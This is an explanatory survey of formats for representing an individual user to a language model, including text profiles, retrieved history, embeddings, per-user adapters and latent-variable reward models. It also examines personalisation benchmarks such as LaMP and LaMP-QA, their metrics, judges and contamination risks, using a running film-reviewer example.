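# Formats for representing an individual user to a language model: text profiles, retrieved history, embeddings, adapters and latent-variable reward models

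## What does it mean to compress a person into a user model?

In language model research, personalisation means adapting a model's output to one person. A language model is a neural network that predicts what text should follow its input, and chat assistants run on such models. A developer usually trains one model and serves it to everybody, so two people who make the same request get much the same answer, even though one may want three dry sentences and the other a page of encouragement. To adapt its answers, a system needs some representation of the person asking.

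Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films or products to show a customer, met this need earlier. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) explains that they usually represent the customer as a list of numbers learned from past behaviour, which works well for ranking but is very hard for people to interpret. Language models widened the choice because they accept ordinary prose as input. A system can now represent a person as a few items from her past, a written description, a learned list of numbers, a small set of extra model weights trained for her alone, or a hidden variable inside a model that scores answers.

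### The encoder and the decoder

One scheme covers all of these. It starts from the user history, H, the raw record of what a person wrote, chose or rated. Most histories are lists of pairs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where x is a situation the person faced and y is what she did in it. An encoder turns the history into a user model, m, which is whatever the system stores or computes about her in order to adapt to her. A decoder takes the user model together with a new situation x and predicts her response y:

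H → m, and then p(y | x, m)

The second expression is the probability that the decoder assigns to the response y, given the situation and the user model. The response may be a single star rating or a whole text.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) implemented this scheme almost literally. One language model received some of a person's past ratings, for instance of offensive text or political opinions, and wrote a short description of her values. A second model received only that description and a new item, and predicted her rating. In other systems the encoder can be a search program, or a training run that produces a file of weights. A search program needs the new situation before it can start, so m depends on x as well as on H, whereas a system can write a description or train weights before any request arrives.

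The word "profile" causes confusion in this literature. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues), the benchmark used in much of the later work, defines a "user profile" as the raw history of a person's inputs and outputs. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the few records given to the model, while Tan and colleagues use it for a written summary. It is safer to use "user history" for the record and "text profile" for a summary in ordinary language.

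### One film reviewer in five formats

Suppose a film reviewer has published 200 short reviews. She likes slow documentaries, writes drily, and almost never gives five stars. Her history is a typical size for this research, as the average user in LaMP's product-rating task has about 188 past reviews. A system now has to draft her review of a new three-hour documentary about a ferry.

The simplest way to tell a language model about her is through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it begins to write. A prompt contains the request and whatever else the designer adds, and the model's weights stay as they were. With retrieved history, a search program looks through the 200 reviews for those closest to the ferry film and copies perhaps four of them into the prompt, word for word, with their stars. With a text profile, a language model goes through the reviews beforehand and writes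 something like this:

> Prefers long observational documentaries with little narration. Short, dry sentences; praises by understatement. Usually three or four stars, five almost never.

The same three lines then serve for every film.

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network learns to assign to a thing so that similar things get similar vectors. Language models first turn every piece of a word into an embedding. A user embedding represents a person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a space in which users with similar preferences occupy nearby regions, so the reviewer's vector would lie near those of other people who rate documentaries high and spectacle low. The vector might hold several hundred numbers, and probably no single one would mean "dry" or "documentary". A system can compare the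 vector with vectors for films, or feed it to the language model before the text, where word vectors would go. Researchers call learned vectors in that position a soft prompt.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples, adjusting its weights so that the outputs in those examples become more probable. Salemi and colleagues set aside the option of fine-tuning a separate copy of the whole model for every user because of the computation and storage that millions of users would require. A per-user adapter needs less of both. The shared model stays frozen, and training changes only a small set of extra weights, usually by LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which stores a weight change as the product of two thin matrices. The reviewer's adapter would hold whatever changes made her 200 reviews more probable given the films. If the training worked, those changes would capture her dry tone and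 her reluctance to give stars, but she couldn't look up which weights encode either trait.

The latent-variable reward model needs a longer explanation, because a reward model writes nothing. It takes a candidate response and returns a number, which should be higher the more a person would prefer that response. Developers use such scores to train language models towards answers that people like, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training data are usually pairwise choices: a person sees responses A and B and picks one. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the choices to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then

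P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives a dry draft of the ferry review a score of 1.5 and a gushing draft 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the reviewer would pick the dry draft with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that choices therefore give information only about differences between scores, and the scale can vary from one user to the next.

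Poddar and colleagues mainly criticize the standard method for fitting one set of scores to everybody. If one user in five resembles the reviewer, and the other four prefer the gushing draft just as strongly, with probability 0.73, the gushing draft wins 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 of the comparisons, about 64 per cent. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices will predict roughly that figure and rank the two drafts in the wrong order for the reviewer. They therefore add a hidden ("latent") variable z to the score, which becomes r(A, z), and infer z from a few choices by the same person. The reviewer's user model would be an estimate of z and its uncertainty. Producing it would require her choices between some pairs of drafts, because her published reviews would not be enough.

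### What compression means here

A user model's compression of a person is best judged by how much someone could still predict about that person from the model alone, without the original data. Some formats take up more bytes than the data they come from, although compression ordinarily means using fewer. Two hundred reviews of sixty words each come to roughly 70 kilobytes of text, and an adapter trained on them can take up megabytes.

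This way of judging a summary has a standard formal statement. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, start from the observation that nobody can say what a good summary of a signal is until they say what it should be informative about. Their example is speech. A transcript contains far less information than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, yet it loses nothing about which words the speaker used. It does lose her voice, which would be a disaster if the task were to identify her. Put in terms of users, their method looks for the m that minimises

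I(m; H) − β · I(m; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and Y is the response to be predicted. The first term charges for every detail of the history that the user model retains. The second rewards details that help with prediction, and β sets the exchange rate between them.

What a user model should keep depends on Y. If Y is the number of stars the reviewer will give the next film, her average rating with a few adjustments for genre may predict it fairly well, and her jokes can be left out. But the jokes are much of what the system needs if Y is the wording of her next review. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) argues that compression for one target can remove the evidence needed for another, and proposes task-specific summaries that link back to the source material where the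 user permits it.

Exact recall is the most demanding target. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) defines a representation as sufficient for a set of queries if a decoder that sees only the representation can give the same answer to every query as a procedure with the full history. If the history contains n independent yes-or-no facts and someone may ask about any of them, the representation needs at least n bits. For example, a system that must recall whether the reviewer gave each of her 200 films more than three stars needs 200 bits if the answers are independent, and another bit for each new review. A user model of fixed size must eventually fail at this. Retrieval avoids this limit because the history stays available outside the model.

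Tishby and colleagues also note that lossy compression cannot convey more information than the original data. In practice, a decoder may still predict better from a compressed user model than from the full history, because it may make poor use of a long and noisy record. Tan and colleagues report that their trained text profiles gave a language model better context for questions about a user than the user's raw history did. Researchers therefore often measure usable information, meaning how much a user model improves a particular trained decoder's predictions. Prediction is also a natural test because there is little else to check a user model against. Tan and colleagues point out that a person's history admits many valid summaries, often with no single correct profile.

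### Tastes, manner and rules

A user model might keep at least three kinds of information from the reviewer's history. The first is facts and tastes, such as which films she has seen and that she likes slow documentaries. The second is how she writes, and a system could capture her short sentences without capturing what she enjoys. The third is the rule she uses to judge a film. Perhaps she forgives slowness when the camera is waiting for something to happen but punishes it when the director is padding. A user model that holds only "likes slow documentaries" would then mispredict her verdicts on padded ones.

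Such rules are central to one psychological account of personality, the Cognitive-Affective Personality System, which describes personality as a set of stable if-then patterns. Features of a situation activate a person's goals, expectations and habits of interpretation, and these produce her behaviour, so she can act differently in two settings and still be consistent. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) starts from this account. *Before You Say It* (2026) writes user models as rules with a condition, a tendency and an exception. One example is a person who deflects when an authority figure challenges him but not when a peer does. In this form, the reviewer's rule would be that if a documentary is slow, she gives it four stars, unless the slowness is padding.

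A person may not want others to write to her the way she writes. *APM* (2026) models the two separately, with one vector for the traits visible in a user's prompts, another for the qualities she prefers in responses, and a matrix that maps the first to the second. Because the mapping can be arbitrary, a system has to learn it from feedback. The reviewer may write drily and still want warm, detailed explanations from an assistant, and her 200 reviews would not show whether she does.

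How much the rules matter seems to depend heavily on the task. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, tested this on LaMP with Flan-T5-base, a small model even then. They scrambled histories by taking the inputs from one list of records and the responses from another. For film tags, news headlines and scholarly titles, correct pairing gave no consistent benefit, and the improvement came from using the right person's responses. Correct pairing did matter for product ratings, which Wu and colleagues suggest is because a digit from 1 to 5 means little unless the model can see the review it belongs to. If the reviewer's reviews and ratings were shuffled, a system could still learn to write drily as she does, but it could not learn how much praise she gives in a three-star review.

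This may show only that a system can do well on headline and title tasks by matching a user's manner and subject matter, with little need for a rule. Later work has looked for tasks that do need one. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates the stored information about a user, which is the same for every request, from the preference that applies to a given request. In one task, a system must infer a user's personality from chats about matters such as work, then choose how to help with an unrelated distressing event. Standard fine-tuning for personalisation mostly reinforced surface correlations and did not produce the mapping from personality to suitable help. However, the personas are synthetic and the mapping comes from published averages across people, so the benchmark tests knowledge of general psychological patterns more than knowledge of the rule particular to one person.

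*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) comes closer to individual rules. Gulaya distilled half of each of 14 public-domain autobiographies into a document of about 7,000 tokens (word pieces) on how the author reasons, then asked a language model to predict the author's reactions in the other half. The document helped most on questions that required interpretation and could make answers worse on questions that required recall. The size of the effect should be treated with caution because this is a single-author preprint with a company affiliation, and language models were the judges. Still, the pattern fits the idea that facts and rules are separate content, and that a user model can be good at one and bad at the other.

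### What to ask of a format

The first question is how much better the decoder predicts a person's unseen responses with the user model than with no information about the person. The answer for a reviewer with 200 reviews may not hold for a cold-start user, who has only two or three, so how much data a format needs is a separate question. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, warns that methods that train weights need substantial data per user and risk overfitting, or fitting accidents of the examples. It adds that retrieval also works less well when there is little to retrieve.

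Text in the prompt makes every request longer, while adapters require training and storage for each person. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) objects that these requirements grow with the number of users. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) tries to remove the per-person training by having a second network generate the adapter from a user's history in one pass.

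The reviewer could read the four retrieved reviews or the three-line profile to see what information the system has about her, but she could not do this with a vector, an adapter or an estimate of z. Correcting the information is harder than reading it. If the profile wrongly listed her as disliking comedies, she could quickly delete that sentence, but she would have to test whether the drafts then changed as she intended. An adapter has no sentence to delete, so she would have to change the training examples and have someone train it again.

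## What do LaMP and its successors test?

Much of the evidence about user models comes from LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues released in 2023. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method for comparing systems. Each LaMP problem consists of an input, the output one person produced for it, and that person's user history. The system receives the input and the history and has to produce the output.

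### Seven tasks and two splits

| Task | What the system must produce | Source | Metric | Average history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Which of two papers an author cited | Citation Network Dataset | Accuracy | 91 papers |
| 2. Film tag | The tag a user gave a film, out of 15 | MovieLens | Accuracy, F1 | 159 films |
| 3. Product rating | The stars that went with a review | Amazon reviews | MAE, RMSE | 188 reviews |
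| 4. News headline | The headline of an article | Huffington Post | ROUGE | 287 articles |
| 5. Scholarly title | The title that goes with an abstract | Citation Network Dataset | ROUGE | 90 papers |
| 6. Email subject | The subject line of an email | Avocado email collection | ROUGE | 81 emails |
| 7. Tweet | The original wording of a paraphrased tweet | Sentiment140 | ROUGE | 18 tweets |

History lengths vary widely around these averages. Film histories have a standard deviation of 331, so a few very active users pull the average up. Salemi and colleagues also set a minimum history length for each task. Five tagged films or ten tweets were enough for some tasks, but a researcher needed at least 50 papers and an Amazon customer at least 100 reviews. A good score on the rating task is therefore weak evidence of how well a method would work for someone who has written three reviews.

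LaMP divides the data in two ways, and the averages above come from the first. In the user-based split, the people in the test set are absent from the training set. They still have histories, which can include items written after the one being tested. For product ratings, Salemi and colleagues picked one of each person's reviews at random and used all the others as the history. In the time-based split, the same people appear in training and testing. Their latest items become the problems and their older items the history, which is closer to how an assistant serves a returning user. The organisers don't release the test answers, so *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports scores on the official validation sets, which are meant for tuning.

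For classification, accuracy is the share of right answers, and F1 combines how often the system is right when it uses a tag with the share of the tag's true uses it finds. For star ratings, the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted and true ratings. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance, so large misses count more. If a system gets three of four ratings right and misses the other by two stars, its MAE is 0.5 and its RMSE is 1. If it instead misses two of the four by one star each, its MAE is still 0.5 but its RMSE is 0.71.

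### From an article to a score

Suppose the film reviewer's piece on the ferry documentary ran as a news article headlined "Ferry Film Takes Its Time, and Earns It". LaMP removes the headline and gives the system an instruction to write one, followed by the article. The user history consists of her other articles and their headlines. Suppose the model then writes "New Ferry Film Takes Three Slow Hours".

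ROUGE-1 counts the words that the two headlines share, which here are "ferry", "film" and "takes". Precision is the shared words as a fraction of the model's headline, and recall is the same count as a fraction of the real one:

precision = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

recall = 3/8 ≈ 0.38

ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.40

Instead of counting all shared words, ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. That length is also three here, so ROUGE-L is 0.40 too. The headline "A Slow Crossing, Worth Every Minute" would score zero on both measures, although it sounds more like her.

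Actual scores on this task are much lower. In 2023, Salemi and colleagues' fine-tuned Flan-T5-base scored 0.153 without history and 0.186 with retrieved history. If both headlines have ten words, that gain is about a third of a shared word per headline. The gain may well be real because it is averaged over more than two thousand headlines, but a reader would struggle to notice it in any one of them.

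Scoring scripts add their own conventions. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes the usual script, which reduces words to their stems, so that "takes" matches "take", and compares each output with a single reference text. If a model's answer to the rating task contains no readable number, the official script assigns 1 or 5, whichever is farther from the true rating. For a four-star review, this produces an error of three stars. The penalty reflects how well a model follows instructions, so it can distort a comparison between two models that represent the user equally well.

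### What counts as correct

In LaMP, the correct answer is whatever the user wrote or chose. This is a sensible standard for prediction and needs no panel of judges, but it marks some reasonable answers wrong. For example, the 15 film tags include "classic", "based on a book" and "twist ending", and all three can be true of the same film, but only the tag the user picked counts as correct.

A user's record can also include choices that someone else made. Salemi and colleagues assign an article with several authors to the first one, and an editor may have written the headline. A co-author may have come up with a scholarly title. In the tweet task, the system must recover a real tweet from GPT-3.5's paraphrase, so the input already contains much of the answer. When Salemi and colleagues gave retrieved history to two models without further training, scores fell slightly on the tweet task, the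 only one where they fell consistently.

Matching a person's past behaviour doesn't show that the output would satisfy them. The reviewer might prefer a better headline than the one she wrote on a deadline. A match also doesn't show that the system has learned why she made her choice. It can predict four stars because the review sounds pleased, without learning her rule about slowness and padding. The rating task includes the full text of the review, and the same small model was off by only about 0.28 stars on average without any history. Salemi and colleagues concede that the task is not very realistic, because real reviews usually come with star ratings. They make a similar point about the citation task, because people choose citations from far more than two papers.

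Each task also uses the same kind of behaviour for the user's history and the test item. In the rating task, the history consists of reviews with ratings, and the model must predict the rating of another review. LaMP therefore does not test whether a user model built from someone's reviews would help an assistant answer her emails or explain a tax form to her.

### Longer texts

Salemi and colleagues chose short outputs because they considered ROUGE better suited to short texts. However, a ten-word headline leaves little room for a person's writing style. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to four longer tasks: completing an email and writing a scientific abstract, a product review, or a Reddit post. The average target ranges from about 93 tokens for an email to about 305 for a review. Average histories range from 34 reviews to 120 abstracts. The Reddit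 average of about 50 posts is a poor guide to a typical user's history because the standard deviation is almost 2,900.

LongLaMP keeps both of LaMP's splits, but the Reddit data have no dates, so Kumar and colleagues divide those posts at random. They call the split with new users a cold start, although its test users have dozens of past documents on average, far more than a true cold-start user would have.

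When the task is to write a review, the system receives the product description, the star rating and a summary of the user's experience. This is fair if the aim is to test style, since the user's history couldn't show what happened when they used a new product. But much of any score then comes from restating the input.

Scoring is the weak part of these benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues (2024) add METEOR, which also credits synonyms and accounts for word order. On Reddit posts, retrieved history raised GPT-3.5's METEOR score considerably, from 0.153 to 0.208, but slightly lowered its ROUGE-L, from 0.140 to 0.137, so whether the history appears to help depends on the metric. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) dropped ROUGE on LongLaMP and used a language model as the evaluator.

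### What the asker wanted

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tests how well a model writes for a user, which is a different task from writing as that user. Its data come from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where a post has a short title and a longer description. The model receives the title as the question and the user's earlier posts as the history. The benchmark hides the description, which usually explains what the asker wants to know and why, and uses it only for scoring.

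Suppose the reviewer asks how to start a film diary. Her description adds that she has given up twice, prefers paper, has ten minutes a day, and wonders whether to record ratings. A language model turns this into four aspects that a good answer should address. A second model, the judge, gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each aspect. These scores are divided by two and averaged, so scores of 2, 2, 1 and 0 give a final score of about 0.63.

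The test set has 2,830 questions in three areas (arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, society and culture). Each question has roughly five aspects. Salemi and Zamani used a language model to remove questions whose answer would be the same for everyone. In a sample of 100 questions, human annotators rated the extracted aspects 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the descriptions.

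The paper also reports a control in which the system was given somebody else's history, which every personalisation benchmark should include. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average score was 0.33 with no history, 0.28 with a random person's history and 0.40 with the asker's own, so the histories carry information about what individual askers want. For GPT-4o-mini, the score barely rose, from 0.468 with no history to 0.471 with the asker's own. The paper's headline improvement of up to 39 per cent comes from a method that adds a planning model trained to predict the scoring aspects. Some of that gain may come from learning what askers in general want, although the scores did rise as the planner saw more of the asker's past questions.

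LaMP-QA comes closer than LaMP to measuring user satisfaction, but askers may leave out things they care about, as Salemi and Zamani acknowledge. The scoring also checks only whether an answer covers the listed aspects, so a long answer that touches on everything could score well without any knowledge of the asker. Some aspects, such as the asker having given up twice, may be impossible to guess from any number of earlier questions, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

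*CoPA*, by Su, Liu and colleagues, uses cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus to derive six factors for scoring answers. This design should give less of an advantage to answers that would please nearly everybody. The benchmark covers 1,985 users.

### Conversations and memory

LaMP treats a person's past as a set of separate items. *A Personalized Conversational Benchmark* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses Reddit threads instead, so the input shows who replied to whom and in what order. The data cover 3,878 users in ten areas, from politics to gaming. The system must write a user's next reply, predict the score other readers gave it, or classify its "sentiment" as positive or negative.

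The task names can be misleading. The sentiment label depends on whether the reply's score passed a threshold, so a cheerful comment that readers voted down counts as negative. Two of the three tasks therefore measure how a community received a person. Li and colleagues report that conversational history improved sentiment classification, which here means predicting votes, by 198 per cent over the best baseline without that history. Only the reply task tests predictions of what the person would do, and its metrics again mostly measure word overlap, with an added measure of similarity in meaning.

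An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also has to judge when a remembered fact is relevant. *PersEvalBench* (October 2026) uses 403 scenarios to test whether a model judge can tell if a response makes appropriate use of the user's history. A response can fail by ignoring something relevant or by including something irrelevant, such as the reviewer's taste in documentaries when she asks for a train time.

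Five model judges were unreliable on these scenarios even when given the full history. They often correctly flagged a response that used the history too little, but classified the problem as using it too much. Humans did substantially better. Language models wrote the dialogues, so the error rates may differ on real conversations.

### Do the metrics measure personalisation?

Salemi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that standard text metrics take no account of the user and may not suit personalised text. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) more specifically criticises ROUGE for assuming one objectively right reference, when a person could be happy with many different texts. It makes the same criticism of metrics that compare meanings, since these also measure closeness to a single reference.

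Results in *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) suggest that the problem matters in practice. On scholarly titles, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.455, while one with 32 billion scored 0.304, even though the larger model was clearly better at predicting star ratings. The larger model may have written good titles worded differently from the originals, but the scores alone can't establish that. Size doesn't fully explain the lower score, because in a related family of models trained for reasoning, the larger model scored higher on titles.

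The usual alternative to text-similarity metrics such as ROUGE has been to have a language model judge the output. *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) proposed separate scores for personalisation, quality and relevance, and found that model judges outperformed text-similarity metrics. *PerQ* (2025) describes a later method, ExPerT, in which a model breaks the output and the reference into small points and compares their content and writing style. *PerQ* also argues that large judges are too expensive for exploratory research, where people need quick feedback. ROUGE costs little to run and gives the same score each time for the same text.

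The order of the answers can bias a model used as a judge. When Salemi and Zamani had Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters choose between two answers, swapping their order changed its choice in 78 per cent of cases. Scoring each answer aspect by aspect worked better. This method picked the same answer as human annotators in 73 per cent of 100 cases, against 58 per cent for a single overall score. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so 73 is useful but far from reliable. The annotators were also strangers who had read the asker's description. Scores also depend on the size of the judge. The average was 0.94 with a 0.5-billion-parameter version and 0.44 with the 32-billion version, so LaMP-QA scores from different judges are not comparable.

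*PersEvalBench*, by contrast, found that its judges were much better at comparing two responses than at rating one alone. The judges and tasks both differ, and a right response paired with a deliberately flawed one is probably easier to judge than two honest attempts at the same question, so neither result settles which method is better in general.

Judges can also reward responses that only sound personalised. *APM* found that gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, gave such responses higher personalisation scores even though they used no information about the user. The model also rewarded general quality. Giving it a description of the user reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, so *APM* has its judge score separate principles instead of forming one overall impression.

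*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can be circular, which matters for comparing formats. Models imitated 50 bloggers, and one of several scoring methods used a judge that first listed five traits of each blogger's style and then checked for them. Text profiles won easily, with 54 per cent of traits present, while the bloggers' own unseen posts reached only 43 per cent. Sawant's explanation is that the profile writer and the judge both pick out the features that a language model notices. When the judge listed a blogger's traits several times, the lists overlapped little.

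Similarity scores from a separate model trained to recognise authorship were almost the same for every format. The imitations scored lower against their target authors (about 0.50) than two random bloggers scored against each other (0.63). These low scores may reflect general marks of machine writing rather than a failure to imitate style through prompts, because the authorship model was trained on human posts from Reddit. Among the imitations, the model usually identified which ones had the same target. The study is a single-author preprint that tested two mid-sized models. Its most useful finding may be that the authorship score, the trait score and a count of common function words were almost uncorrelated, so a format can improve one without improving another.

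The most direct response to these problems is to ask the user. Salemi and Zamani agree that the original asker would be the best judge, but consider it impractical to bring the same person back for each new study. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) argues that personalised research assistants still need evaluation by real users. It uses a model judge to find clear errors, such as a statement about a researcher that contradicts her papers, and treats subjective quality separately.

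### Has the model already seen the answers?

Most of LaMP comes from the public web, as does much of the text used to train language models. Salemi and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on some of the data and could do worse on new cases. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes contamination with only a test's inputs from contamination with both inputs and answers, which lets a model copy the target text without solving the task. LaMP's writing tasks are exposed to the second form, because a web page with a news article or an abstract normally has its title at the top. In Salemi and colleagues' example of the scholarly-title task, the answer is "Attention is All You Need", one of the most famous titles in machine learning. A model could produce it from the abstract without any information about how the paper's authors choose titles.

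The email task was meant to guard against testing models on data they had trained on. It uses the Avocado collection, which is available only under a restrictive agreement, so models are unlikely to have trained on it. But the restriction also deters researchers. Those who obtain the emails can rebuild the task with a script from LongLaMP's website, but many researchers skip it. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* follows a series of earlier papers in using only the six public tasks. Much of the evidence therefore omits the task least likely to have been in training data.

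LaMP-QA is similarly exposed, since the descriptions it hides from the system are public on StackExchange. So are benchmarks built on Amazon or Google reviews. Tan and colleagues accept that contamination may have inflated their absolute scores on such data, but think it less likely to explain their method's whole advantage over others, because the public text is the same for every method. This defence is reasonable but incomplete. If a model has memorized a headline, it may score well with no history, which would make every user model look less useful than it is. Or a few articles by the same journalist might help it recall the headline, and retrieved history would then get credit for a score that came from memorization. Tan and colleagues suggest testing on private logs, or on data that appeared after the model's training ended.

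## What does retrieved history keep?

Retrieved history keeps the selected items unchanged. The system doesn't summarise the other items, so they have no influence on the answer.

### From a request to a prompt

In LaMP, Salemi and colleagues divide the procedure into three steps. First, a function turns the input into a search query. For the headline task, the query is the article without the instruction to write a headline. Then a search program, or retriever, scores every item in the person's history against the query and returns the k highest-scoring items. Finally, another function joins those items to the input to make the prompt.

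LaMP compares several retrievers. BM25, a standard formula, scores an item by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It matches "ferry" with "ferry" but not with "boat". A dense retriever, such as the Contriever model LaMP uses, turns the query and each item into embedding vectors and scores the item by their dot product, so two texts about similar things can match without sharing words. A recency retriever ignores the query and takes the newest items, and a random retriever serves as a control.

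In the prompt for headlines, the system writes each retrieved item as a headline in quotation marks, followed by "is the title for" and the article. It joins the items with "and" and puts the new request at the end.

With k = 4, the prompt leaves out the film reviewer's other 196 reviews. Because retrieval searches by subject, a search for ferries and documentaries may never find her review of a slow thriller, even if that review shows her dislike of padding most clearly. Four reviews are also too few to show how often she does something. Suppose she gives five stars to 2 per cent of films and another reviewer gives them to 25 per cent. Four reviews picked at random would contain no five-star rating 92 per cent of the time for her and 32 per cent for the other reviewer, so a prompt without one is only weak evidence that she rarely gives five stars.

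### The first results

The table gives LaMP's results for new users with a fine-tuned Flan-T5-base. The middle columns show results with one item from the user's history. For the last column, Salemi and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the retriever and the number of items.

| Task (metric) | No history | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | BM25 | Contriever | Tuned |
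|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.688 | 0.734 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.258 | 0.248 | 0.246 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.450 |
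| Email subject (ROUGE-1) | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.572 | 0.587 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.521 | 0.524 | 0.528 |

Salemi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23.5 per cent with fine-tuning and 12.2 per cent without it, the latter using models such as the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL. These results are for 2023 models. In the table, the gain from no history to the tuned setting varies by task, from about 4 per cent on tweets to 55 per cent on email subjects.

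A random item from the person's own history helped on five of the seven tasks. It hurt slightly on ratings and scholarly titles, where an item found by search helped. But part of the benefit doesn't depend on whose history is used. On email subjects, a random item from anybody's history raised the score from 0.379 to 0.473, nearly half of the full improvement, probably because any example shows the model what subject lines in that collection look like. Comparing retrieval with no history at all therefore overstates how much the model learns about the individual.

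No retriever was best on every task. When the test items were a returning user's latest ones, using only the newest item from the user's history gave better results on citations and film tags than using items chosen by BM25 or Contriever. Adding more items improved results on most tasks but worsened them on some.

### Training the retriever on the output

BM25 and Contriever retrieve items that resemble the request, but the most useful item may be on another subject and have the right tone. Search engines usually learn to rank from examples in which people have marked the relevant documents, but nobody can mark which of a user's 200 reviews would best help a model write the next one. In *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024) instead trained the retriever on the quality of the text that the language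 model produced.

They start from Contriever and turn its score s for each item d into a probability of choosing that item for the input x:

π(d | x) = exp(s(x, d)) / Σ exp(s(x, d′))

To save computation, the sum includes only the 16 items that Contriever ranks highest. In one training method, reinforcement learning, the system samples an item, puts it in the prompt and scores the output against what the person wrote. The reward is that score minus the score for the item the untrained retriever would have picked. For example, if an old review of a lighthouse film leads to a headline with a ROUGE-1 of 0.40, and the untrained retriever's choice leads to 0.25, the reward is 0.15 and the review becomes more likely to be sampled next time.

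The other method, distillation, has the model write an output with each of the 16 items separately. It converts the 16 output scores into target probabilities with the same exponential formula, then trains the retriever to match them. These targets are fairly close together. If only one item leads to the right film tag, it gets a target of e / (e + 15), or about 0.15, and each of the others gets about 0.06. ROUGE scores that differ by a few hundredths give almost equal targets. This may partly explain why distillation did better than reinforcement learning on citations and film tags, where an answer is either right or wrong, though it also did better on email subjects.

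Training the retriever produced modest gains. With a frozen Flan-T5-XXL and four items in the prompt, distillation raised citation accuracy from 0.636 with Contriever to 0.668, and reinforcement learning raised headline ROUGE-1 from 0.183 to 0.191. Both trained retrievers did slightly worse than the untrained one on scholarly titles.

Choosing a retriever separately for each input helped more. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani gave a selection model six options, including one that used no history. The better version used the prompt and finished output from every option to pick one, so it needed six generated answers per input. It raised film-tag accuracy to 0.430, against 0.396 for Contriever, and cut the rating error from 0.299 to 0.264. The no-history option accounted for 8.5 to 18.4 per cent of the wins, depending on the task. Ties counted as wins for every tied option, so these figures show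 that history was often unnecessary, not that it did harm in every such case.

### Which part of an item helps?

An old article can help because it is about the same subject as the new one or because the same person wrote it. Wu and colleagues separated these explanations by choosing the item in four ways:

- at random from everybody's histories
- by similarity to the input, from a sample of everybody's items about as large as one person's history
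- at random from the person's own history
- by similarity to the input, from the person's own history

The comparison used the six public LaMP tasks and a fine-tuned Flan-T5-base. Similar items from the general pool improved results on film tags and scholarly titles but worsened them on the other four tasks. Random items from the user's own history did better on most tasks, and similar items from that history did best on almost all. Similarity therefore helped mainly when the search was restricted to one person's history.

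In the scrambling test described earlier, most of the benefit came from the person's own past outputs, and matching each output to its correct input mattered only for star ratings. On scholarly titles, for example, random papers by the same author scored 0.421 when each title was paired with its own abstract and 0.428 when Wu and colleagues paired the same titles with the wrong abstracts.

On headlines, a prompt with only the person's past outputs did about as well as one with complete input-output pairs. It did better on film tags and scholarly titles, but worse on ratings, where the pairing matters. Prompts with only the past inputs did worse on every task tested.

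Dropping the inputs also frees space. Flan-T5-base was limited to 512 tokens of input in these experiments, and a film description runs to about 90 words while its tag has one to four. When Wu and colleagues used the freed space for more of the history, F1 on film tags rose from 0.571 to 0.626, and ROUGE-1 on headlines from 0.182 to 0.188. The film-tag score probably rose because a long list of someone's past tags shows how often she uses each one, which a handful of complete items can't show. It is less clear whether the gain would persist in a model with room for both the tags and the descriptions.

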